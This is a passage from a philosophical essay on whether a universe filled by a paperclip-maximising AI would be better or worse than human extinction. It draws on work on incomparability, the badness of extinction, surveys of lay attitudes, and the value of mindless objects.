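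If we keep adding suffering to the paperclip universe, it eventually becomes clearly worse than extinction. By Chang's reasoning, the original paperclip universe must then also be comparable with extinction. But this reasoning closely resembles the heap puzzle, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, although removing all of them does. Chang recognised the resemblance and argued that her cases are different, but critics such as Luke Elson aren't convinced.

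John Broome explained the cases by vagueness instead. Some people are clearly bald and some clearly aren't, but for others it is neither true nor false that they are bald, and counting their hairs won't settle it. "Better than" is also vague, so it may be neither true nor false that the paperclip universe is better than extinction, whereas Raz would say it is false.

Broome also argued that vagueness rules out incomparability. His argument relies on his "collapsing principle", which holds that if it is false that $Y$ is better than $X$, but not false that $X$ is better than $Y$, then it is true that $X$ is better than $Y$. Suppose we keep adding songbirds to a paperclip universe that is initially incomparable with extinction. At first it is false that either future is better. With enough birds, the paperclip universe is clearly better. If the boundary is vague, then for some intermediate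 numbers of birds it is false that extinction is better, and neither true nor false that the paperclip universe is. But the principle implies that for those numbers it is true that the paperclip universe is better, so the boundary can't be vague. Broome thought the boundaries were obviously vague, so he gave up incomparability. Erik Carlson, Elson and Gustafsson have produced counterexamples to the principle, so this argument is weaker than the simpler point that everyone already accepts vagueness and may not need anything more exotic.

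It's also possible that one future is better and we just don't know which. Chang replies with a case in which ignorance seems unlikely. You taste a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and like neither more, and you still like neither more when the tea is made slightly more fragrant. Nobody is better placed than you to know which tastes better to you. This is convincing for drinks but less so for universes, because people may be the best judges of which universe they prefer without having any special authority on which is better.

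The small-improvement test can't distinguish between these explanations, because a person would give the same three answers whether the futures were incomparable, on a par, vaguely ranked or ranked in a way that nobody can discover. But the explanations don't all imply the same advice. Raz thought that a person may reasonably choose either of two incomparable options, because neither is worse. Chang thinks that reason can't guide such a choice, but that when options are on a par, a person can rationally commit to one of them. Wlodek Rabinowicz treats two things as on a par when it is reasonable to prefer the first and also reasonable to prefer the second. If paperclips and extinction are on a par in this sense, people who rank them in opposite orders needn't be mistaken.

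### Trading down

Many people suspect that gaps are irrational because a person who has one can end up worse off through a series of steps that each seem harmless. Suppose someone is choosing the future with a dial, currently set to $P^+$, the paperclip universe with the songbird. A visitor suggests turning it to extinction. The person has no preference between the two and agrees. The visitor then suggests the plain paperclip universe, and the person again has no preference and agrees. They have now lost the songbird and gained nothing. If they pay the visitor to bring it back, they are where they started but with less money, and the visitor can repeat the process.

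This doesn't work on someone who ranks $P$ and $E$ exactly level. They prefer $P^+$ to extinction, so they refuse the first change.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case of someone who keeps switching between law and music, each time for a slightly worse career. Nien-hê Hsieh replied that this person misunderstands what makes a career worth choosing. A career takes commitment, and somebody who has chosen music may come to appreciate it in a way that makes it the better choice for them. But this reply doesn't help much with the dial, because committing to a universe full of paperclips doesn't make it better.

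Broome's reply applies more easily here. He thought choosing law over a good career in music is also a decision against any worse career in music. Similarly, a person who gives up $P^+$ for extinction has already decided against $P$, which is the same future without the bird, so they should refuse the second change. They can still change their mind, but then they must disown the earlier choice. Broome saw a puzzle only if they endorse both choices at once. Chang gets a similar result from commitment. When two options are on a par, a person can create a reason to stay with one by committing to it, and that reason still applies when the next offer comes.

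A drawback of Broome's reply is that whether the person may turn the dial from $E$ to $P$ depends on whether it ever pointed to $P^+$, even though the available futures are the same either way. Some people will find it strange that the past matters here. But remembering what they gave up isn't much to ask of someone, and if they do, the visitor gets nothing. The argument shows that people with gaps have to keep track of their choices, but not that they shouldn't have gaps.

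### Take the sugar

Uncertainty raises a different problem. Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010) discusses people who have no preference between two things, even after a "mild sweetening" of either one. Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder* illustrates Hare's puzzle with two closed boxes and a coin that has already landed. You have no preference between a ski trip and a beach trip, and adding $20 to either one doesn't give you a preference.

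| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Larger box | Ski trip and $20 | Beach trip and $20 |
| Regular box | Beach trip | Ski trip |

Hare's advice is to take the larger box. Each box gives you an even chance of either trip, but the larger one also has $20 in it. As he explained to MIT News, he represents such preferences with a set of value functions instead of a single one. Some functions in the set put skiing ($A$) above the beach ($B$) and others do the reverse, but all of them count the $20 as an improvement. So every function $u$ in the set gives

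$$\tfrac12 u(A^+) + \tfrac12 u(B^+) > \tfrac12 u(B) + \tfrac12 u(A),$$

where the plus signs stand for the extra $20. The functions disagree about the trips, but they all favour the larger box.

Miriam Schoenfield and others think you may take either box. If the coin landed heads, the larger box has the ski trip and $20, and you don't prefer that to the beach trip in the regular box. If it landed tails, the larger box has the beach trip and $20, and you don't prefer that to the ski trip. So you already know you don't prefer what is in the larger box to what is in the regular one, and it seems odd that you should have to choose the larger box anyway.

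Doody shows that the two sides can't be reconciled. Without the $20, the boxes offer the same prizes at the same odds, so it seems you should be indifferent between them. Adding $20 to the larger box makes it better however the coin landed, so you should now prefer it to the regular box. But Schoenfield's side says you don't have to prefer it. Anyone who accepts gaps must give up one of these steps or disagree with Schoenfield.

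Suppose that, in place of the holidays, a fair coin has settled which of two policies will lead to the paperclip universe and which to extinction, and that one of the policies also saves a songbird whichever way the coin landed. On Hare's view, someone with a gap between the two futures who doesn't know the result should choose the policy that saves the bird. This seems right, because every reason they have to choose the other policy applies equally to this one, which also saves the bird. Philosophers still disagree about it, though, and Hare's view has a strange consequence. The person knows in advance that if they found out how the coin had landed, whichever way it was, they would no longer have to choose the policy that saves the bird.

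## What makes extinction bad, and whether paperclips add to it

It helps to know what makes extinction bad before comparing it with a paperclip universe. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, separates going extinct, the process of dying out, from being extinct, the condition of there being no people afterwards. This is like the difference between dying and being dead. One person may dread a painful death but not mind the thought of no longer existing, while another would mind no longer existing even if the death were painless.

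Almost everyone agrees that going extinct is bad if it makes people suffer or kills them before their time. People disagree about the state of being extinct. On *equivalence views*, it adds nothing to the badness of going extinct. On *further-loss views*, it is bad in its own right because of everything that will never happen. On *pro-extinctionist views*, it is better than continuing to exist.

Some simple notation shows how this affects the ranking. Let $D$ be the badness of the dying and $L$ the badness of losing humanity's future. Let $A$ be whatever the paperclips, the AI and its side effects add to the universe, which could be positive, negative or zero. Extinction ($E$) and the paperclip universe ($P$) then fall short of flourishing by

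$$S_E = D_E + L, \qquad S_P = D_P + L - A .$$

The paperclip universe is better than extinction if $S_P$ is smaller than $S_E$, which means

$$A > D_P - D_E .$$

$L$ has dropped out, because humanity loses its future either way. The three families of views differ mainly on $L$, which is zero on equivalence views, positive on further-loss views and negative on pro-extinctionist ones. So people who hold different views can disagree completely about how bad extinction is and still agree about whether paperclips would be worse. But their reasons for their view of $L$ often affect what they should think about $A$.

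### If only the dying is bad

The main argument for an equivalence view is that once everyone is gone, nobody is left to miss humanity, so it is hard to say for whom being extinct is bad. The philosopher Jan Narveson defended a view of this kind in 1967. He saw nothing bad in people freely deciding not to have children, even if this eventually ended the species, and concluded that we have no duty to keep humanity going. On this view, a catastrophe that kills everyone is the worst possible catastrophe only because it has the most victims.

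If an AI and an asteroid would kill everyone in the same way, and the AI and its paperclips add nothing good or bad, the two futures are equally bad. Someone who thinks this can be indifferent between them without being content with either, since both are horrific, just as they can be indifferent between an asteroid that kills everyone by hitting the Pacific and one that does so by hitting the Atlantic.

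The tie is fragile, though, because people could easily die differently in the two cases. Suppose a persuasive maximiser convinced everyone to stop having children, then waited about 120 years for the last people to die of old age. If it convinced them honestly, with good arguments, an equivalence theorist would have little to object to, and would much prefer this to a nuclear war. The maximiser might instead kill everyone instantly and without warning. Followers of Epicurus, who held that death can't harm the person who dies, would find nothing bad in that. Most other people would object, because the victims would lose the rest of their lives.

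A lack of warning also matters because knowing about extinction in advance could itself harm people. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that if we knew humanity was about to end, many of us would become despondent and lose interest in much of what gives our lives value. A fast AI takeover would spare people that, but an asteroid spotted years ahead would not. Someone with an equivalence view could therefore prefer the paperclip universe without caring about paperclips.

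They could also have the opposite preference. An equivalence view is only about what makes *human extinction* bad, so its holders can still care about other beings. If the AI suffered, $A$ would be negative, which could break the tie.

### If the lost future is bad too

Many people find Narveson's conclusion about childlessness hard to accept. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing obviously wrong with one person's celibacy, but called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

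Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument for a further-loss view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills 100%. He expected most people to see the bigger difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because survivors of the first could rebuild, while the second would end everything that humanity might still achieve. Mogensen (2023) similarly argues in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too early, so extinction seems special in that nobody outlives the victims.

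How much extinction would take away depends partly on how many people would otherwise have lived. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined humanity lasting another 10 million years, with a steady population and lives of 100 years. That makes 100,000 successive lifetimes with about 5 billion people in each, or 500 trillion people. If a world is better the more total happiness it contains, losing those future people is far worse than the deaths of everyone alive today.

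Other further-loss views don't depend on adding up happiness. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggested that early extinction would be unfortunate because it would leave important business unfinished. *Unfinished Business* develops his suggestion. Such business includes a complete scientific theory of the universe and a just and peaceful world.

Extinction involves these losses too, however large they are. The loss of 500 trillion future lives is an excellent reason to prefer flourishing to a paperclip universe, but it is not by itself a reason to prefer extinction to one.

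The kind of loss can still make a difference through $A$. Someone who cares about happiness would consider whether the AI feels anything and whether it takes the place of others who would have. Someone who cares about great works of art might notice that the maximiser would destroy museums for their material, while after an asteroid they would slowly decay. The maximiser might well complete some human projects. It would need excellent physics to turn galaxies into paperclips, so it could arrive at the complete theory that human scientists were looking for. That would finish the scientists' project if the aim was only for the theory to exist, but the project would remain unfinished forever if the aim was for people to understand the universe.

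### How bad people judge extinction to be

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's prediction about what most people think. They first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said yes. In the main experiments, participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of people, and one that kills 100%. The researchers used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make a recovery more believable.

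Most participants ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked only these participants which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% or the one between 80% and 100%. They counted people who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

Different groups saw different versions. In one, the catastrophe killed zebras instead of people, and in another it made people sterile instead of killing them. A third version reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences. In a fourth, survival led to a very long future without war, crime or sadness, even if 80% of people had died first. The table shows how many participants found extinction uniquely bad.

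| Version | British public (1,251 people) | US public (855) | Oxford students (196) | People focused on existential risk (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The last column covers people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Schubert and colleagues ran the US and student samples as replications of their own study. The general pattern held, but in the US the sterilisation version no longer differed significantly from the plain one.

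Parfit was right about most people, at least when they get no further prompting. It would be a mistake, though, to conclude that three quarters of the British public hold an equivalence view. Suppose a person thinks the badness of the dying is proportional to the number of deaths, and that survivors would recover completely. The first difference is then $0.8D$ and the second is $0.2D + L$, so the second is greater only if

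$$L > 0.6D .$$

Someone who thinks the lost future is half as bad as everybody's death would give the same answer as someone who thinks the lost future isn't bad at all. This may also help explain the zebra and sterilisation results. If the immediate harm seems smaller, a smaller further loss is enough to outweigh it. Schubert and colleagues similarly concluded that people focus on the victims and neglect the long term unless prompted to consider it.

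The utopia result is harder to interpret because that version changed several details at once. It made the future wonderful, guaranteed that humanity would recover, and mentioned that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Any of these changes could have affected people's answers.

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports later surveys that support the simpler finding. In two American samples, 69% and 66% of participants said extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, as did 70% in a Chinese sample. The surveys didn't repeat the comparison between 80% and 100%. But the reasons American participants endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations, as well as the pain of the people dying. On average, participants also considered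 a painless extinction bad. These answers suggest many people care about further losses, even if they give them less weight than Parfit did.

Neither team asked people to imagine anything taking over after humanity, so their results are evidence about how people judge $D$ and $L$, but not about whether people would prefer paperclips to extinction.

### If being extinct is an improvement

Between 6.5% and 9% of the people in Coleman and colleagues' three surveys said extinction would be good. Some philosophers have also thought it would be good, or at least better than survival.

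David Benatar argues in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. A person who exists has some pain and some pleasure in their life. If they had never existed, the absence of that pain would be good and the absence of that pleasure wouldn't be bad, so he thinks never existing is better. As Mogensen quotes him, Benatar concludes that it would be better "if there were no more people (and indeed no more conscious life)".

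A critic can ask why the absence of pain should count in favour of an empty world if the absence of pleasure doesn't count against it, since nobody is there to notice either one. Benatar answers that this difference explains common judgements, such as many people's view that there is a reason not to create a miserable child but no matching duty to create a happy one.

Benatar separates extinction by killing from extinction by people ceasing to have children, and accepts only the second, so he isn't recommending that anybody build a maximiser. Most other pro-extinctionists also think that murdering everyone would be terrible, but they would consider the resulting empty world an improvement.

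Benatar's reasoning implies that a paperclip universe without suffering is better than survival, just as an empty universe is. If the AI or its subsystems suffer, the paperclip universe would be worse than an empty one and might not be better than survival. Someone who wants as little suffering as possible would have to compare this suffering with what humans and animals would have gone through.

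Other pro-extinctionists have reasons that would lead them to rank the two outcomes differently. The nineteenth-century philosopher Eduard von Hartmann thought existence so bad that humanity should keep developing science until it found a way to end all life in the universe. Human extinction alone wouldn't do that, but an unconscious maximiser would come much closer, so von Hartmann would have had a reason to rank paperclips above extinction. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, by contrast, wants people to stop having children for the sake of the rest of nature. Mogensen mentions the philosopher Paul Taylor's similar suggestion that other living things would greet our disappearance with a hearty "Good riddance!" A machine that turned the forests and oceans into paperclips would destroy those living things too, so someone who favours extinction for nature's sake should find the paperclip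 universe much worse.

Even if an empty universe is better than survival, it may not be good. Simon Knutsson, who thinks nothing has positive value, considers an empty world the best possible one but wouldn't call it good. He could rank it above every other world and still find nothing in it to be content with.

### Whether the maximiser would count as humanity

So far, "humanity" has meant human beings, but philosophers often use the word more broadly. Torres points out that "human extinction" has several meanings that can lead to conflicting conclusions about which future is best.

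In 2013 Bostrom defined humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, to include descendants who had evolved or altered themselves so much that biologists would no longer call them *Homo sapiens*. He thought such a change needn't be a catastrophe. But a paperclip maximiser is also intelligent and comes from Earth, so by this definition humanity survives in the paperclip universe, and might last for billions of years, even though every human being is dead. Someone who wanted above all for humanity to survive would then have to prefer paperclips to extinction. The 2018 commenter expressed a somewhat similar idea in saying that the maximiser "flourishes".

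According to *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), people who tried only to maximise the chance that a civilisation of human origin survives would have no reason to work on AI alignment, because an AI that killed everyone would still leave such a civilisation behind.

Bostrom's definition can handle this case because survival isn't his only test. He defined an existential risk as one that could either end Earth-originating intelligent life too early or permanently ruin most of its chances of developing well. In the paperclip universe, such life survives but those chances are ruined, so he can still call it a catastrophe. The survival of "humanity" in his sense therefore doesn't mean that something good has happened. The same is true of humanity in the ordinary sense. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of an AI that creates a nearly worthless future but keeps some humans alive, much as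 we conserve giant pandas.

The definition needs repair if extinction is meant to cover everything we want to avoid. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, proposes adding the word "sentient", so that extinction means the premature end of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. An unconscious maximiser then no longer counts as a survivor, though a conscious one still does, even if it cares only about paperclips. But Greaves also notes that it needn't be a catastrophe if an AI without feelings replaces us and goes on to create large numbers of happy beings.

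Toby Ord's definition in *The Precipice* (2020) deals better with the conscious maximiser. It includes any new kinds of moral agents we might give rise to, meaning beings that can respond to moral reasons. A machine that responds only to the number of paperclips doesn't qualify, even if it is conscious.

Mogensen suggests that the right definition depends on why we want humanity to survive. If we want to conserve something valuable that already exists, our successors should resemble us in mind and body. If we care about the values that will shape the future, our successors could be very strange, as long as they became that way through changes we would have reason to endorse. The paperclip maximiser meets neither condition, since it isn't like us and got its goal by accident.

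In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns defends a much narrower definition of humanity that requires human bodies as well as reason, culture and flourishing. If a virus destroyed everybody's ability to reason, she thinks humanity would end even though the species lived on, because the abilities that made it distinctive would be gone. She also thinks humanity would end if machines replaced us, even if they were conscious, made scientific discoveries and enjoyed their lives. She argues that human bodies matter because of the kinship we feel with our own kind, which may matter to us even if it doesn't matter from the point of view of the universe.

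Finneron-Burns concludes that the survival of intelligent life without humans is no better than human extinction. If that is right, the paperclip universe isn't better than extinction merely because an intelligent machine survives in it. But the conclusion also applies to a civilisation of happy machines, and a definition of human extinction isn't enough to support it. Even if humanity has ended in both cases, the happy machines enjoy their lives, while a universe after extinction may have nobody in it. To call the mach civilisation no better, we would have to assume that only humanity matters, or that nothing else matters enough to make a difference. Without that assumption, the absence of humanity doesn't show that a universe of paperclips is worth nothing.

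## Whether a universe of objects with no minds has any value

Suppose the paperclip maximiser has no experiences, and no other life exists or ever will. Once humanity has died out, one universe contains paperclips and the other contains rock and gas, with nobody in either to use a paperclip or admire a rock. Many people would call the two equally worthless, and there is a short argument for that view:

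1. Only things that affect some mind have value.
2. Once humanity is gone, neither universe contains a mind.
3. So from then on nothing in either universe has value, and neither is better.

If we assume the years before extinction are the same in both cases, we can ignore them. Both universes are worth exactly nothing, so this is a tie rather than a preference gap.

The second premise is true by assumption here, although a real maximiser might be conscious. The first is more doubtful, partly because "affect" is vague. The premise could mean that a thing has value only if it changes what somebody experiences, or that it has value only if somebody cares about it. The latter reading is a weaker requirement, since people can care about things that nobody will ever experience.

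### Moore's two worlds

In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick held the stricter view that the ultimate good is "Desirable Consciousness". He accepted that beauty is objective in the sense that one standard of beauty holds for all minds, but he wrote that no one would think it rational to aim at producing natural beauty that nobody could ever contemplate. He knew that some people seem to live as if they disagreed. An artist may work without thinking about who will see the result, and a scholar may care more about knowledge advancing than about any particular person having it. Sidgwick still thought the artist's work would not be worth producing if nobody could possibly look at it.

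The philosopher G. E. Moore thought it rational to create beauty that no one could ever see. In *Hedonism* (1903), the third chapter of his *Principia Ethica*, he asked readers to imagine two worlds that no human being could ever see. One has mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in perfect proportion, and the other is a heap of filth with no redeeming feature. (The paperclip case excludes animals as well as humans.) Moore thought it would still be better for the beautiful world to exist, and that we would have a duty to bring it about if we could do nothing more useful.

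Sidgwick's claim covers every case, so a single exception would refute it, even a hypothetical one. Moore admitted that nobody will ever face the choice he described. He also said that any real choice affects conscious beings, and that some of those effects should always come before mere beauty.

The experiment is hard to do fairly, though. Most people imagine the beautiful world from somewhere with a good view, so they have already put an observer in it. Moore even described the filth as whatever is most disgusting "to us". Sidgwick could reply that the beautiful world would be much better to visit, and that people mistake this for its being better even if nobody visits. Moore's own definition of beauty strengthens that reply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), he defined the beautiful as that which it is good in itself to contemplate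 with admiration. If an unseen mountain is beautiful in this sense, it would be good for somebody to admire it, but that leaves open whether the mountain is good when nobody does.

Moore soon retreated from this position. In *The Ideal*, a later chapter of the same book, he called the value of unseen beauty "so small as to be negligible" compared with the value of being conscious of beauty. By 1912 it seemed to him that nothing could be good unless it contained both some feeling and some other form of consciousness. *The Last Man* (Lamb, 2018) also quotes his 1942 reply to critics, where he wrote that no state of affairs can be good unless somebody is having an experience. On the 1912 and 1942 views, the beautiful world, the paperclips and the rocks all have no value.

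Moore gives very little argument in the passages where he changed his mind. He considered much the same question twice, with great care, and reported opposite impressions, which is a reason to be wary of both.

His later view was still not Sidgwick's. Sidgwick had argued that because a world without pleasure has no value, pleasure must be the only ultimate good. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Moore thought this didn't follow. Let $a$ be the value of admiring contemplation by itself, $b$ the value of a beautiful thing by itself, and $c$ any extra value that comes from somebody contemplating a beautiful thing that really exists. The total is

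$$a + b + c .$$

Even if $b$ is zero, $c$ may be large, so beauty can matter a lot in a world with people in it. In a universe without minds, only $b$ is left. The argument for a tie therefore requires only that $b$ is zero, for beauty and for everything else. Someone can accept that without believing that pleasure is the only good.

### Paperclips compared with rocks

If Moore was right in 1903, the argument that the paperclip universe and the empty universe are equal in value fails, but that doesn't make the paperclip universe better. A maximiser would use the mountains, seas, moon and stars of his beautiful world as raw material. Unless paperclips are more beautiful than all of these, the empty universe is better by his early standard.

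A participant in the 2013 thread *Is a paperclipper better than nothing?* suggested that the value of things nobody sees might be a reason to let the AI die along with everything else, but wasn't sure they valued unseen rock formations. Another said that turning the universe's cool things into paperclips would make them less cool, and someone replied that majestic paperclip engineering might be cool too. A third participant chose the AI because they valued anything that brings order out of chaos, "at least a tiny bit". So people who agree that unseen things can have value may still disagree about which universe has more of it.

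Moore's word "negligible" can also mislead when the thing in question is a whole universe. Suppose, to invent a figure, that a beautiful planet nobody sees is worth a billionth of one good human life. If the maximiser took apart a hundred billion billion such planets, the loss in human lives would be

$$10^{20} \times 10^{-9} = 10^{11},$$

or a hundred billion good lives, which is roughly the number of people who have ever been born.

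Anyone who finds this absurd could adopt a suggestion from the participant who was unsure about rock formations. That participant would prefer even a tiny amount of flourishing life to a lifeless universe full of unobserved beauty, but might prefer the more beautiful of two lifeless universes. Unobserved beauty would then be only a tie-breaker, which could make the paperclip universe worse than the empty one but could never outweigh somebody's life.

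### The last man

In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley described the last survivor of a collapse of the world system, who destroys every living thing he can. No other people are left for him to harm, and none will come later. Routley thought the man would still be acting wrongly, even if he killed painlessly. Routley was arguing against the liberal principle that people may do as they wish provided they don't harm others or do themselves irreparable harm, since that principle would permit the destruction.

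Routley anticipated the objection that the man may simply be a vandal, and that we object to his motive. In Routley's second example, radiation has left a large population unable to have children. These last people humanely kill the wild animals, farm all the usable land and replace the forests with quarries and plantations. They may only be meeting reasonable needs, or keeping busy so as not to brood on the end. Routley still thought they behave badly, because they leave the world "an ugly and largely wrecked place".

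Both examples involve killing animals, which have minds, so a person could object for the animals' sake and still accept the first premise. An act can also be wrong without making the world worse. Lamb points out that Routley's original paper never mentions intrinsic value, and the example by itself shows at most that the liberal principle is too permissive. Some people think it is wrong to break a promise to the dead even when nobody is worse off, and they could say something similar about the last man.

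Routley's colleague Stanley Benn used works of art as his example, which avoids the problem with animals. He imagined that every person was certain to die next Christmas Day, and thought that anyone who cared about art would feel additional regret if some outstanding works perished at the same moment. Lamb doubts that many people share this feeling. Don Mannison, another early critic, held that a world without valuers is automatically a world without values, and asked what anyone could say to people who lack the intuition. A survey might measure how many people have it, but not whether they are right.

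Suppose instead that the last person alive, with no animals left on Earth, has a switch that will start an unconscious paperclip maximiser an hour after her death. Many people might think it wanton of her to press it. But they may only be disapproving of her attitude, so suppose that she leaves the switch alone and a falling rock hits it. Anyone who still thinks the result is a pity, with nobody to blame, has to believe that the universe itself has become worse, and it is hard to say how many people would.

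Mannison's position relies on the weaker reading of the first premise, that value depends on somebody caring. Routley and Routley (1979), in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism*, set out the reasoning that often lies behind it. Values depend on the preferences of valuers, those preferences depend on the valuers' interests, and valuers are persons, so values depend on the interests of persons. They thought the argument was valid but said we should not accept all its premises. The step from preferences to interests looks especially weak in the paperclip case, because the 2018 commenter liked the idea of humanity leaving a permanent mark but did not expect to gain anything from it.

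Without that step, value depends only on what valuers prefer, and people alive today can have preferences about a universe with nobody in it. Robert Elliot pointed out in 1978 that a valuer needn't exist at the same time as the thing they value. If Routley wanted stands of mountain ash to exist in 2078, their existence then could have value even if he was dead. So a person can accept that all value comes from minds and still deny that the two universes are equal in value, since both once contained people who preferred one to the other.

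Routley disliked making value depend on preferences, which can change with what people "see on television". On that view, if an advertising campaign made everyone love paperclips, the paperclip universe would become better even though the paperclips hadn't changed.

### The buried library and the permanent mark

The 2013 case of two lifeless planets, one with copies of the Earth's museums and libraries buried inside it, avoids one fault of Moore's experiment, because both planets look like unremarkable lumps of rock and nobody can be swayed by the view. The respondent who preferred the planet with the libraries, but by less than five dollars, may have seen a tiny value in them, or may not have fully believed that nobody would ever find them. If a discovery would be worth a billion dollars to this person, believing there is a one-in-a-billion chance of it is enough to make the libraries worth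 a dollar.

Their refusal to pay isn't evidence against Moore's early view, because five dollars buys a sandwich that somebody will enjoy, and Moore valued the right kind of conscious enjoyment far above unseen beauty. Another participant thought the libraries had no value unless something would one day take the universe apart and record what it found.

Even a strong preference for the libraries would favour extinction, since a maximiser would use up the real ones.

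People who like the paperclips as a mark or memorial must therefore value something other than a record of human culture. One participant in 2013 reasoned that people invented paperclips, so an AI making them would be "a sort of memorial to humanity" that might last until the end of the universe. They admitted that this preference might be confused, but thought it was enough to choose between two otherwise worthless futures. But they also preferred the AI to a self-sustaining population of trilobites, so they gave the memorial more weight than a tie-breaker.

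When the 2018 commenter gave a similar reason, someone objected that they had never heard of anyone caring what happens after *everyone* dies, though people commonly care what happens after their own death for the sake of those they love. On this view, a mark has no value if nobody sees it.

The usual reply is that we don't think people are foolish to care about things they won't live to see. They make wills, worry about their reputations and plant slow-growing trees. But in each case somebody will still be around to inherit the money or sit under the tree. These cases show that a thing can matter to a person who will never experience it, but not that it can matter if nobody ever will. We need cases like Benn's paintings or the buried library to show that, and people are divided about those and mostly lukewarm.

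It is also unclear why paperclips would be the better mark to leave. Extinction would leave ruins, footprints on the Moon and a few probes drifting between the stars. A maximiser would eventually scrap whatever it could reach of this small but varied record and leave an enormous number of paperclips instead. A visitor could learn little from them beyond the fact that someone had wanted paperclips.

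If size and permanence are what matter, paperclips aren't special. A participant in the 2013 thread suggested that anyone who found paperclips too interesting should imagine a machine that makes supermassive black holes instead. Such a machine would change the universe at least as much, and a black hole reveals almost nothing about what went into it. Anyone who would take no comfort in the black holes must value the paperclips for some connection with humanity, such as the fact that we designed them. But nobody designed the universe of paperclips, which came about by accident.

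Another story from the thread suggests that this matters. The Sun is about to destroy the Earth, and humanity can send one uploaded mind to safety on a probe. The mind is that of a man who loves making paperclips and will certainly become a paperclip maximiser. Polls show 51% in favour of sending him and 49% against, and you have a virus that would secretly destroy the probe. The participant who invented the story noticed that the paperclips seemed more acceptable because the public supported the launch and it would go ahead unless somebody interfered. People may value a memorial because they chose it, whereas in the ordinary story the paperclips are mainly a memorial to the mistake that killed everyone.

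### Whether a preference is evidence of value

One participant in *Is a paperclipper better than nothing?* asked "Have utility to whom?", since nobody will have preferences once we are all dead. The reply was that a person can prefer one future over another now without existing in either. That is true, but another participant pointed out that what people care about isn't obviously the same as what is valuable.

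If getting what we want is good for us even after death, the paperclip universe slightly benefits the 2018 commenter, and the empty universe slightly benefits somebody who wanted the mountains left alone. The benefit belongs to a life that is already over and doesn't make the paperclips themselves valuable. Which universe benefits people more depends on how many people wanted each outcome and how much.

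A preference is evidence of an independent value only if people would be less likely to have the preference without that value. This is doubtful for libraries and memorials, because people would probably feel some attachment to the buried library whether or not it had any value. They learn to care about such things in a world where others read the books and visit the graves, and they keep caring when a thought experiment removes the readers and visitors. Sidgwick's artist, absorbed in the work and not thinking of an audience, is a good example of how an interest can persist without the original reason for it.

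The same suspicion applies to people who feel nothing about a world without minds. Sidgwick appealed to his readers' intuitions after reflection and to the ordinary judgements of mankind, but hardly anybody has had to form a judgement about worlds that no one can see. People who feel nothing may simply not care about such worlds, without having judged them worthless.

Someone who is unsure can still end up with a preference. Suppose they are 90% confident that nothing matters without minds, and think that if they are wrong about this, the mountains and stars are worth more than the paperclips by some amount $d$. The empty universe then comes out ahead by

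$$0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times d = 0.1d .$$

If they put more weight on the permanent mark, $d$ is negative and the paperclip universe ranks higher. They would be indifferent only if they were certain of the first premise or thought that the considerations on each side cancelled out exactly.

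## Why a varied civilisation is ranked above identical objects

In 2018, Christiano compared a universe of diverse conscious beings with one of identical paperclips. The two differ in both minds and variety, so people could prefer the first because they care about minds, variety, or the combination. Considering two more universes helps to separate these reasons.

| | Everything the same | Everything different |
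|---|---|---|
| No minds | Paperclips: identical objects | Curios: sculptures, crystals and machines, no two alike, with nobody to look at them |
| Minds | Repeated bliss: one happy experience, copied everywhere | Flourishing: a civilisation of very different people who live well |

The universe of curios would be about as good as flourishing if only variety mattered, and the universe of repeated bliss would be at least as good as flourishing if only happiness mattered. Many people feel that both lack something important, but they disagree about how much.

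### How different theories rank the four

According to classical utilitarianism, an outcome is better the more happiness it contains, after subtracting the suffering. On this view, both mindless universes have a value of zero, and the better of the other two is whichever gets more happiness out of the available matter and energy. That is probably repeated bliss, because once engineers have found the most efficient happy experience, making anything else would waste resources. Futurists call matter arranged in this way "hedonium".

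| What matters | Order, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Only happiness and suffering | Repeated bliss, flourishing, then curios and paperclips level |
| The same, plus a little for unseen beauty | Repeated bliss, flourishing, curios, paperclips |
| Knowledge and friendship as well as happiness | Flourishing, repeated bliss, then curios and paperclips level |
| Happiness, especially in many different forms | Flourishing, repeated bliss, then curios and paperclips level |
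| The number of paperclips | Paperclips, then the other three level |

The second row depends on the curios being prettier than paperclips, and the third and fourth depend on the extra goods outweighing some lost happiness. On every view except the maximiser's own, flourishing is better than paperclips. We therefore can't infer from Christiano's observation about what most people prefer whether they value variety, since the minds would be reason enough for that preference.

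Utilitarians can value variety as a means, since a diverse civilisation may learn faster and be less likely to make the same mistake everywhere. But under utilitarianism and most other theories of how to compare populations, variety has no value for its own sake. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by the philosopher William MacAskill based on joint work with Christian Tarsney, derives this from two widely accepted principles. Under the Pareto principle, a change is an improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Under anonymity, two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of people at each level of welfare.

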